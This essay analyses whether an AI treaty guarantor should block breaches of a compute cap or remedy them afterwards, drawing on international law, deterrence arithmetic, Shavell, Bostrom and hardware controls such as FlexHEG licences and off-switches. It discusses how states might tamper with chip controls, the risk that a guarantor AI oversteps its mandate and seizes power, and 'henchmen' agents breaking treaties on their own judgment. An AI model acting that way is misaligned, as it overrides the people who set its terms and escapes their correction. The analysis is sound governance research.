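# Preventing Treaty Breaches or Remedying Them Afterwards: The Choice for an AI Guarantor

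## What it means to guarantee a treaty

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. No government above the states can make them keep it, so they sometimes look to a guarantor, a third party responsible for ensuring compliance or responding to breaches. In the past, the guarantor was usually another state or a group of states. A newer idea is to give this job to an AI system, possibly a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

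An AI could guarantee a treaty in two ways. It could block prohibited actions, so that states cannot break the treaty even if they want to. Or it could leave states able to break the treaty and apply a remedy after a breach. The term "remedy" covers ending the breach, repairing its effects, compensation and punishment.

No AI guarantor exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys controls on AI hardware and rates their readiness. The controls that would be most useful for verifying a treaty mostly still need research or remain speculative, and those ready today would do little for a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will to adopt it is missing. Even their draft leaves enforcement to a coalition led by the United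 States and China, with human inspectors on site.

That draft does supply a realistic example. Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to train any AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and appoint an AI guarantor to oversee the agreement. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is commonly measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. Scher and colleagues set their ban at the same threshold, a little below the training compute of several strong 2025 models, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

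A violation would take a thousand AI chips roughly 29 days. This assumes that the chips are Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for counting AI chips, and that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40 percent of its rated peak. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the cap after 2.5 million seconds.

### The stages of a violation

A violation by A would begin with a decision by its leaders. A would then gather chips, electricity and engineers. The prohibited act would be the training run that crosses the cap on day 29. Any harm would come later. A might use the new model to break into B's networks, gain a military lead from it, or lose control of it. Detection and response could come at any stage. B might learn of the plan from an informant before the first chip arrives, or learn of the model only when A uses it.

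The guarantor could block the preparation or the run by keeping chips from reaching A's site, refusing to authorise the job, or cutting the power on day 28. It cannot block the decision itself without controlling A's government. But the prospect of a remedy can influence that decision, because leaders who expect to lose the model and face a penalty may never start. After day 29 the guarantor can still halt an ongoing run, have the model deleted, order compensation, or impose a sanction, meaning a penalty to punish the breach or deter others.

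So the guarantor can respond after the breach and still prevent the harm. On day 29 A has the model's weights but has hurt nobody, because it still has to test, adapt and deploy the model. If the guarantor notices the breach on day 30 and gets the weights deleted on day 35, B has suffered a breach but no attack. How much this helps depends on the time between the breach and the harm, and a system dangerous enough to cause damage during training would leave no time to respond.

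The gap also depends on the point at which conduct breaches the treaty, as a dispute over dams on the Danube shows. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and operate a joint system of locks on the river. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia started building a substitute on its own territory in November 1991. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, while that construction was still under way. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 percent of the water into its own canal. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held in 1997 that the construction was only preparation, which Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned. The breach came with the diversion, so Hungary had acted prematurely.

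On that reasoning, B could not treat a half-built data centre as a breach of a ban on training. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by banning the preparation too. Their draft prohibits any cluster larger than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so A could not break the training rule in any useful time without breaking the cluster rule well beforehand. By removing the extra chips, a guarantor would remedy the cluster breach and prevent the training breach.

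### How international law answers a breach

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (text from the Centre for International Law). They require A to stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, to offer assurances that it will not repeat it.

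A also owes full reparation. It must first make restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation, unless that is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. It must then compensate for any remaining financial damage, including established loss of profits. For injury that neither can make good, A owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. In the example, deleting the weights would be only partial restitution, because A's engineers would keep what they learned while producing them. Paying compensation would not release A from the cap, because the duty to perform the obligation survives the breach. By contrast, the economic theory of efficient breach accepts a violation if the violator gains more than everyone else loses.

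If A refuses to stop or to pay, B may take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes A under international law, such as a trade concession, until A complies. Chatham House, a London policy institute, traces the practice to the 1800s. B must first call on A to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute over Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, defended the diversion as a countermeasure to Hungary's earlier breach, but the judges found it disproportionate.

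Countermeasures are meant to induce compliance. The International Law Commission states explicitly that they are not punishment, so an AI guarantor meant to punish would need authority from another source. A state that takes countermeasures also acts at its own risk, because if B is wrong about the breach, B becomes the wrongdoer. A trusted account of what A's chips did would therefore help B a great deal, even if the guarantor providing it had no power to act on it.

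B's other option is to suspend or end the treaty. Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* permits this after a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Training past the cap would clearly qualify. If the treaty has only two parties, the victim may terminate it or suspend all or part of it. If there are more, the rules are stricter. The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret training run by one member of an arms-limitation pact might.

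The procedure is slow for a case like the example. B must notify A and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections, in which time a thousand H100s could finish three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. If A objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

Termination is also an odd way to protect a treaty's purpose. It releases B from the cap, so B is no longer the only state observing it, but it leaves A's model in place and frees both sides to train larger ones. The judges in the Danube case similarly noted that ending the treaty in 1989 would not have brought Czechoslovakia any nearer to having the dams completed.

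Nearly all of this depends on what other states are willing to do. The court can hear a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and those states must then carry out the judgment. Hungary and Slovakia had still not carried out their 1997 judgment years later. The United Nations Security Council can order measures up to armed force, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto them. Otherwise, states must rely on self-help in what the International Law Commission calls a "decentralised system", which it says is open to abuse, and more so where states are unequal. If B is small and buys most of its electricity from A, its right to take countermeasures is of little use. Larger states might step in on its behalf, but the Commission described that practice in 2001 as controversial and embryonic.

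An AI guarantor would change who decides and who acts. It would not have these rights automatically, because the rules on countermeasures give them to states. A and B would have to write its powers into their treaty. They have wide freedom to do so, because special rules agreed by the parties take precedence over both the Articles on state responsibility and Article 60. The limits on force in the United Nations Charter would still apply.

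### Degrees of impossibility

Strictly speaking, blocking a breach means making it impossible, so that A could not exceed the cap with any amount of money, time or ingenuity. Real mechanisms only make a breach slow, expensive or likely to fail. How far they fall short of strict blocking depends mostly on whether the guarantor knows where the chips are.

The prospects are fairly good for known chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility with a single point at which an operator can cut the power. They argue that complete shutdown remains reliable if finer controls leave doubt. However, shutdown would also stop A's lawful work, and their analysis covers only technical feasibility. The facility would presumably be on A's territory, and A's soldiers could remove the inspectors and reconnect the power, but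 A would then be violating the treaty openly rather than secretly.

Hidden chips are much harder to detect. Satellites can pick out a facility of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility of 1,000 has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If operators do try, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They expect about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

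What a hidden cluster can do depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals they compare set a numerical cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The times below assume the same speed per chip as before and no further losses from running the chips together.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
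| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

With a cap of 10²⁴, A could break the treaty in under a year using hardware that fits in a shipping container. With a cap of 10²⁷, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years, and an informant might well expose it in that time. A high cap is therefore much easier to make nearly unbreakable, but it also permits more powerful systems. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to build a dangerous system, which lowers the sensible cap towards levels that are easier to exceed in secret. Proposed chips that would block forbidden work, such as the FlexHEG design, would not help with older hardware that A had already hidden, so a guarantor that relies on preventing breaches still needs a plan for responding to them.

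### Guarantor or ruler

A guarantor holds A and B to terms they chose, while a ruler makes policy for them. If the treaty limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a guarantor that stops a run there is doing what both states asked. If it decides that the limit is too generous and starts stopping runs at 10²³, it has become a ruler, even if its judgment is sound and the change makes the world safer. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties amend a treaty by agreement, so one practical test of whether the AI is still a guarantor is who can change the limit.

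A guarantor's claim to obedience comes from consent. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that obey their state except where an order would violate a designated treaty, defends treaties as a standard for AI behaviour on the grounds that states negotiated and agreed to the terms, unlike rules that a private company writes alone. The "night-watchman" proposal, for an AI confined to a minimal protective role, likewise depends on keeping the system's mandate narrow.

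Keeping the guarantor narrow may be difficult because the job requires great capability. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about bargaining among advanced AI systems, describes a central arbitrator that only verifies voluntary commitments and probably has no other goals. The essay suggests that agents with unusual preferences would accept this more readily than an overseer that punishes. Yet the arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than everyone it checks. As they improved, it would have to grow by drawing resources from them, and it might take more than they gain from being able to trust one another. A system that far ahead of A and B could also rule them if it chose to, and only its design would prevent this.

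Interpretation also blurs the line. Suppose A trains two models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each and then merges them into one. The treaty may not specify whether that counts as a single run. A guarantor that decides by reading the text in light of the treaty's purpose is doing roughly what a court does, but many such decisions could add up to a treaty that neither A nor B would have signed. A and B could instead negotiate each question themselves as it arises, but the merged model would remain in A's data centre while they did so.

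## The case for blocking breaches that cannot be repaired

The case for blocking rests on breaches that make compensation and punishment impossible. Compensation requires a victim that still exists, and punishment requires a violator within reach and an enforcer still strong enough to act. Most treaty violations leave all of these in place. When Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, Hungary lost most of the river's flow, but it still had a government that could go to court, and there were still two states the court could give orders to. If A broke the training cap and lost control of a model that went on to destroy both governments, no one would be left to bring a claim or pay one.

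### What makes harm irreversible

Harm is irreversible here if nobody could afterwards restore what the victims lost or give them an adequate substitute. This can happen even if nobody dies. If A's model weights leak and thousands of strangers copy them, no court can recover every copy. If A gains so much power from its breach that no other state can make it give anything up, B's loss is permanent, even if B's people are alive and A could easily afford to compensate them.

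Whether a breach can be remedied also depends on its scale. Nobody can reverse a death, but a state that has unlawfully killed ten people can compensate their families, and the institutions that order the payment survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses two thresholds for harm on a larger scale. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanent damage to its future potential. The lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population, and world output fell by an estimated 15 percent at most in the Great Depression.

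Of the two thresholds, only the existential one strictly requires permanent harm. The world economy might recover from a lost decade, but an event of that size could easily wreck the courts, governments and trade that any remedy depends on. A treaty could therefore reasonably treat both kinds of harm as beyond repair.

### When a threat deters

A guarantor may not need to block a breach if the prospect of punishment stops A's leaders from attempting it. Let g be A's gain from the breach, p the probability of punishment and S the size of the sanction, in the same units as the gain. If A's leaders care only about the average outcome, they expect the breach to be worth g − pS. The threat deters them when

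g < pS.

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to A, the probability of punishment is 0.5, and the largest sanction other states can impose is 15. The expected punishment is 7.5, so A expects to come out 2.5 ahead and deterrence fails. Deterrence would work if the sanction were above 20, or if the probability of punishment were above two thirds. If the largest possible sanction were 8, better detection would not deter A, because even certain punishment would be smaller than the gain.

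This assumes that A keeps its gain after the punishment. If the guarantor can also take the gain away, say by deleting the model before A has used it, A gets the 10 only when it escapes punishment. The condition becomes (1 − p)g < pS. With the same numbers, A weighs an expected gain of 5 against an expected sanction of 7.5, so the threat works. If the breach is irreversible, the guarantor cannot take the gain away, and the same sanction is too weak.

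The condition also leaves out the harm to everyone else. A breach worth 10 to A might harm B by 12 or 12 million, and the same sanction would deter it in either case, but the harm determines how bad the result is when deterrence fails. A guarantor can accept threats that work nine times in ten if it can compensate the victims of the tenth breach, which it cannot do if that breach is a catastrophe.

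### How deterrence fails

A sanction cannot take more from A than A has to lose. An embargo cannot cost A more than its trade is worth, and leaders who already expect to lose office or a war have little left to threaten. This limit does not matter if A would gain little from the breach. An even chance of a sanction of 15 deters a breach worth 5 to A, however much harm the breach would do. But a decisive lead in AI could be worth a great deal to A, and a government that believed this might accept any sanction its rivals could impose.

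Detection is uncertain as well. If the chance of catching and punishing A is 10 percent, a sanction must exceed 100 to deter a breach worth 10. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 H100s, which suggests that low odds are realistic for some violations. However, poor detection is a reason for blocking only if the block works without detection. A guarantor that cannot find a cluster cannot cut its power either. It would have to control the supply of chips beforehand, or rely on chips that block prohibited work wherever they are.

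A successful breach may also put the violator beyond punishment. Bostrom illustrates this with a variant of the Cold War that he calls "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could expect to destroy the other's submarines. In his variant, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived relatively unscathed, or at least might have expected to. Fear alone could have started a war, since each side would have known that the other faced the same temptation. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create such a situation.

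Suppose other states could impose a sanction of 30 on A and have a 50 percent chance of detecting a breach. The expected punishment is 15, enough to deter a breach worth 10. If there is also a 60 percent chance that the new model puts A out of reach before anyone responds, the expected punishment falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 6. The threat no longer deters the breach, even though the sanction and the quality of detection are unchanged.

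Finally, A may not understand the danger to itself. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of Castle Bravo's yield and not in the one about the atmosphere.

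If state A makes such a mistake with a training run, it would have held back had it known the truth. The guarantor could warn A, which may be enough if A believes the warning. A fixed penalty for crossing the cap would also help, because A only needs to understand the penalty. Threatening A with the consequences of a disaster would do very little, since A does not expect one. In a race, though, knowing the danger may not be enough. Bostrom doubts that the Manhattan Project's leaders would have stopped for a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere if they thought Hitler might get the bomb first. He sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

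### Acting before the harm

Domestic law faces a version of this problem whenever a factory or power plant could do more damage than its owner could pay for. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating their behaviour beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether a party could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each method costs to run. He concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation.

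A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how limited assets and the chance of escape weaken the incentive to be careful. Let h be the harm from an accident, y the assets of the party that causes it, and q the probability that the victim sues. Under liability alone, the party takes as much care as if the harm were

q × min(h, y),

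where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. With harm of 1,000, assets of 100 and an even chance of a lawsuit, this comes to 50. The party takes precautions suited to an accident one twentieth as bad as the real one. If the harm grew to a million, its precautions would stay the same.

Regulation avoids this problem because a party must meet the safety standard before it may carry on the activity. But in Shavell's model the regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average risk. Safer parties then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that it is usually best to lower the standard somewhat and use liability to push the more dangerous parties beyond it. If parties' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, however, liability adds nothing to regulation. This is plausibly true of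 a treaty against catastrophe, because no state could pay for more than a small fraction of the damage.

Regulation still leaves open when to intervene. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention, and who intervenes. A later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), follows the same outline and distinguishes intervention before an act, after the act whether or not it does harm, and after harm.

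Shavell gives an example of why a violator's limited assets favour acting earlier. An act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so society would like to stop the act. If the law penalises only actual harm, the person faces a 10 percent chance of losing everything they own, which deters them only if they own at least 500. If the law instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Similarly, a penalty for crossing the training cap could be much smaller than a penalty for the resulting disaster, and it would fall due while A could still pay.

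So low assets are first a reason to punish the act rather than wait for the harm. Shavell favours outright prevention when sanctions of any kind would be too weak, or when prevention costs less. In his example, it makes sense to fence a reservoir because catching people who pollute it is difficult. Preventing bad driving would take a police officer in every car, so the law punishes bad drivers instead. Blocking a monitored data centre with a single power switch is fairly similar to fencing the reservoir, while blocking every small, hidden cluster in the world would be more like putting an officer in every car.

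Prevention also requires the authorities to know what is worth preventing. Shavell notes that fire regulations require sprinklers, which are easy to judge and to check, but generally don't cover details such as how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. A numerical cap on training has the same advantage, because the guarantor can count operations far more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. However, the cap will also stop some harmless runs.

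This argument concerns people and firms under a government with courts and police, and Shavell describes much of his discussion of actual law as conjectural. A and B have no courts or police over them, so they would have to build their own means of blocking breaches and agree on who controls it.

### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

In his paper, Bostrom applies similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".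 In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Bostrom's main thought experiment is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of potential bombers. The threat of punishment would not stop them, even if every one were certain to be caught. Bostrom argues that only preventive policing could stop them, which would require states to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. States would need this system in advance, because it would take years to build and the first attack might come days or even hours after the dangerous discovery.

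The point about timing applies to a treaty. If a guarantor relies on chips that block forbidden work, manufacturers must build that feature in before A starts its run.

The point about people whom no threat can deter applies less well to states. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is weak against Bostrom's thought experiment, because a few would be enough, but it is stronger when the parties are states, which are few and whose leaders usually want to survive. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom thinks a general halt is unrealistic and extremely costly, but he accepts that it can make sense to hold back particularly dangerous lines of work, as A and B's cap would.

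Bostrom looks to global governance to address dangers that come from states, and his proposals include more than blocking. To remove the risk of a safe first strike, he suggests dismantling all nuclear weapons under inspections as intrusive as necessary. Alternatively, the governing institution could keep its own arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried to break out. This arsenal would deter a breach or help defeat a state that committed one, but it would not make a breach impossible. Bostrom also accepts later remedies for harm that builds up slowly. Even in his scenario of much worse global warming, governments could hold polluters accountable afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped.

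Bostrom has substantial reservations about the argument. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that the case for stronger policing and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests that it may be prudent to start with limited measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely.

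### How far the argument reaches

A guarantor that wants to prevent irreversible harm must stop A while stopping is still possible. The last chance to do so may come long after the first breach. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, A would be in breach once it connected a seventeenth H100 outside a monitored facility, years before it could reach the training cap. The guarantor could ask A to remove the extra chip, argue about it for months and remove it by force if necessary, without any risk of catastrophe, so making the connection physically impossible would add almost no protection.

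A training run on a thousand chips leaves less room to intervene before serious damage is done, and none if the model could do that damage during training. Shavell's framework allows for stepping in at an earlier breach to stop a later one. He treats each violation as a single act for simplicity, but notes that preventing a shooting may in practice mean responding when someone brandishes a gun.

The case also depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose that stopping a run forfeits benefits worth C, and that the run would otherwise cause harm H with probability r. Stopping it is worthwhile when rH > C, or r > C/H. If the harm would be a catastrophe a thousand times as large as the lost benefits, a risk above 0.1 percent justifies blocking. The strong 2025 models trained slightly above the cap caused no catastrophe, so the risk from any one such run was probably low then, though better algorithms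 will raise it.

If H is large enough, the formula justifies blocking almost anything. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as losing a run, a one-in-a-million risk would be enough to justify blocking, and nobody can confidently estimate risks that small. A guarantor that applied this reasoning case by case could soon stop runs far below the cap. Bostrom expects that, after a few great cities were lost to easily made bombs, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A and B can avoid giving the guarantor that much discretion by deciding in advance which acts are dangerous enough to block, in the spirit of the night-watchman proposal.

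The risk that the guarantor comes to rule A and B counts against blocking, because that harm could also be irreversible. Suppose that, over the life of the treaty, deterrence alone would leave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and blocking would reduce it to 0.5 percent. If the blocking guarantor had a 2 percent chance of seizing power permanently, and A and B considered that equally bad, they would be safer with a weaker guarantor that could only threaten punishment.

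## How an AI guarantor could block a prohibited action

To keep A's training run below 10²⁴ FLOP, a guarantor must control something A needs. Existing proposals would give it control over A's chips, the AI agents that carry out A's orders, or enough physical force to stop A from outside, which is the only option that requires a superintelligence.

### A processor beside every chip

The most detailed proposal for chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They argue that automatic enforcement would help where deterrence fails, as it may with terrorists or very powerful states.

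The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and encrypt and sign whatever leaves. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to break into the case, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source so that A and B could both check it for hidden controls.

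The same device could support two kinds of treaty. In a verification-based agreement, the processor would only produce trustworthy records of what the chip did, so A could still exceed the cap and the other parties would have to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor would block the forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect verification to be more stable in most cases.

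An ordinary program could enforce a simple cap without any AI. For rules that need more judgment, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests running a language model on the secure hardware to search the chip's logs for disguised work. An AI guarantor could also hold one of the keys that authorise new rules or permit chips to operate.

### Counting a training run

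No single chip in A's cluster would come near the cap. With a thousand chips, each performs about 10²¹ operations, and the work looks like ordinary arithmetic to any one guarantee processor. The processors therefore have to add up the work across the whole cluster.

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for chips to track the size of a run. Each chip starts with an empty memory, a new identity and a counter set to zero. Its guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data the chip holds, with the number of operations each has performed. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, it sends the list too. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and, for those already there, keeps the higher number. The sum of the operations on the list is the size of the run so far.

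A single running total would count some work twice, although it would be simpler than a list. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and returns its own result with a running total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000. The list records 2,000 for one chip and 1,000 for the other, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

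In A's case the sum would reach 10²⁴ on day 29, and the processors would then block any further operations in that run. Unlike a power cut, this would leave A free to use the chips for other work.

The list also covers the two models of 9 × 10²³ FLOP that A wanted to merge. If A trained them separately, the total on their combined list would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the processors would block the merge. A and B would still have to agree that a merged model counts as one run, but they would have to settle this when they wrote the rule, because the program must either allow the merge or block it.

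Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle because it comes without a list and may contain the results of earlier training. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where the data came from, or that the processors could block its use until some time has passed. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ through a series of permitted runs. With a cap of 10²⁴, A would need ten full runs on its thousand chips to reach 10²⁵. These would take 9.5 months of computing and nine waits of three months, or about three years in total. The delay would slow A down without strictly stopping it, but A would have to keep the project secret for a long time.

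The count also doesn't distinguish training a model from using one. When A runs a lawful model of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the model's answers inherit its list, so a large cluster could push the total past 10²⁴ without training anything. The rule therefore needs a way to identify training. Petrie and Aarne include a test for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model during training, among the tools engineers still need to develop.

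### Signed rules and expiring licences

A and B will sometimes want to change the rules, and the processors must be able to tell an agreed change from one that A wrote alone. Each state authorised to approve updates would hold a secret signing key, and the processors would store the matching public keys. A processor would install an update only if it carried valid signatures from enough different authorised states. If A and B are the only approvers and the processor requires both signatures, neither can raise the cap alone. The treaty could require fewer signatures for adjusting a number within an agreed range than for replacing the whole program.

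A might also ignore an update that lowers the cap. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each version of the rules expire after a set period, for example three months. The chip would then lock or fall back on a restrictive set of basic rules until A installs a current version. Anyone who can withhold a signature from a new version would have considerable leverage, so the treaty also needs a procedure for disagreements over amendments.

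An operating licence also expires, but it applies to a particular chip or job, while a ruleset normally treats all users alike. A can find out beforehand what a ruleset forbids, but the guarantor can refuse a licence for reasons that no chip could detect. If an informant reveals A's plan, or A claims to have lost a thousand chips in transit, the guarantor can stop renewing the licences for the chips involved.

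*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence check into the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control a simple function the chip needs, such as part of its addition or the routing of its data. Each circuit would hold a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. To obtain an allowance, the circuit generates a random number, which A passes to the guarantor. The guarantor signs a licence that works only for that number, so A cannot reuse the licence. The allowance falls by one with every operation, and at zero the circuit stops working. Ten thousand of these circuits would add about 0.5 percent to the area of an H100.

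The chip has to stop by default because A controls what reaches it. A could block a command to shut down, but it gains nothing by blocking a licence, because the chip stops without one. Petrie and colleagues regard licence expiry as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The chips don't need an internet connection, since A could carry the licences to them on a storage device.

Whether a licence prevents a breach depends on how long it lasts. Suppose A's chips need a new licence every seven days and the guarantor learns of the plan on day 20. It refuses the renewal due on day 21, when the run has used about 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and A never reaches the cap. If the licences last three months, A finishes on day 29, two months before they expire. Very short licences would put lawful work at risk whenever communications failed, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days.

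Another weakness of licences, which fixed rules do not share, is that A can complete its run if the guarantor suspects nothing and keeps renewing the licence. A and B could combine licences with fixed rules by letting chips do small jobs freely and requiring a specific licence, granted after an audit, for large ones.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary arrangement in which A locks its own chips to the cap for a fixed period. A could not undo the lock, and B could verify it and lock its own chips in return. If neither wanted to go first, they could take turns locking a few chips at a time. They could also promise to renew well before the locks expire, so that each side would have some warning if the other refused.

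### What engineers can build now

Several components of FlexHEG already existed when Petrie and Aarne reviewed them in April 2025, but nobody had combined them into a complete system.

| Component | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Signed records of what a chip ran | Nvidia had an early version for a single server |
| Processor to check the work | Programmable network cards were on sale and might be adaptable |
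| Enclosure that responds to tampering | On sale for small security devices, but not for AI chips |
| Counting operations across a cluster | A sketched method |
| Automatic checks against treaty rules | A research plan |

There was also a prototype that monitored a chip's power use. An enclosure for AI chips is harder to build than one for a small security device, partly because it must let out the heat from the chips, which can reach 1,200 watts each. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a dedicated project could fit FlexHEG parts to existing types of chip within two to four years if integration went smoothly. If manufacturers built the parts into new chips instead, these would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. However, the 2026 survey of hardware controls described earlier found that the controls most useful to a treaty mostly needed research.

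Licences might arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update, a change to a chip's built-in software, might add them to current chips. However, it considers this version very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, unless perhaps cameras or other safeguards reveal the tampering. Manufacturers may not cooperate voluntarily, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects that a regulation or treaty would probably have to require the feature in future chips.

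Tampering is a serious risk for every version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, and notes that most high-performance chips appear to be designed without important precautions, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they cannot estimate the cost per chip. Petrie's design uses thousands of separate circuits to make tampering much more laborious, but it is mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A is a state and needs to unlock only 1,000, so it is a harder opponent than Petrie mainly had in mind.

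### Agents that refuse orders

A's leaders would order engineers or, increasingly, AI agents to run the training job. Treaty-following agents, which the Institute for Law & AI proposes in *Treaty-Following AI*, would refuse the order.

The proposal responds to the danger of AI "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a state but indifferent to its legal obligations. They might break a treaty without being asked because they judged that it would benefit their state. If A's agents did this, B could not easily tell whether A had ordered the breach, and A could not easily prove that it hadn't. Henchmen would also lack some of the restraints on human officials, who may have moral objections or fear prosecution.

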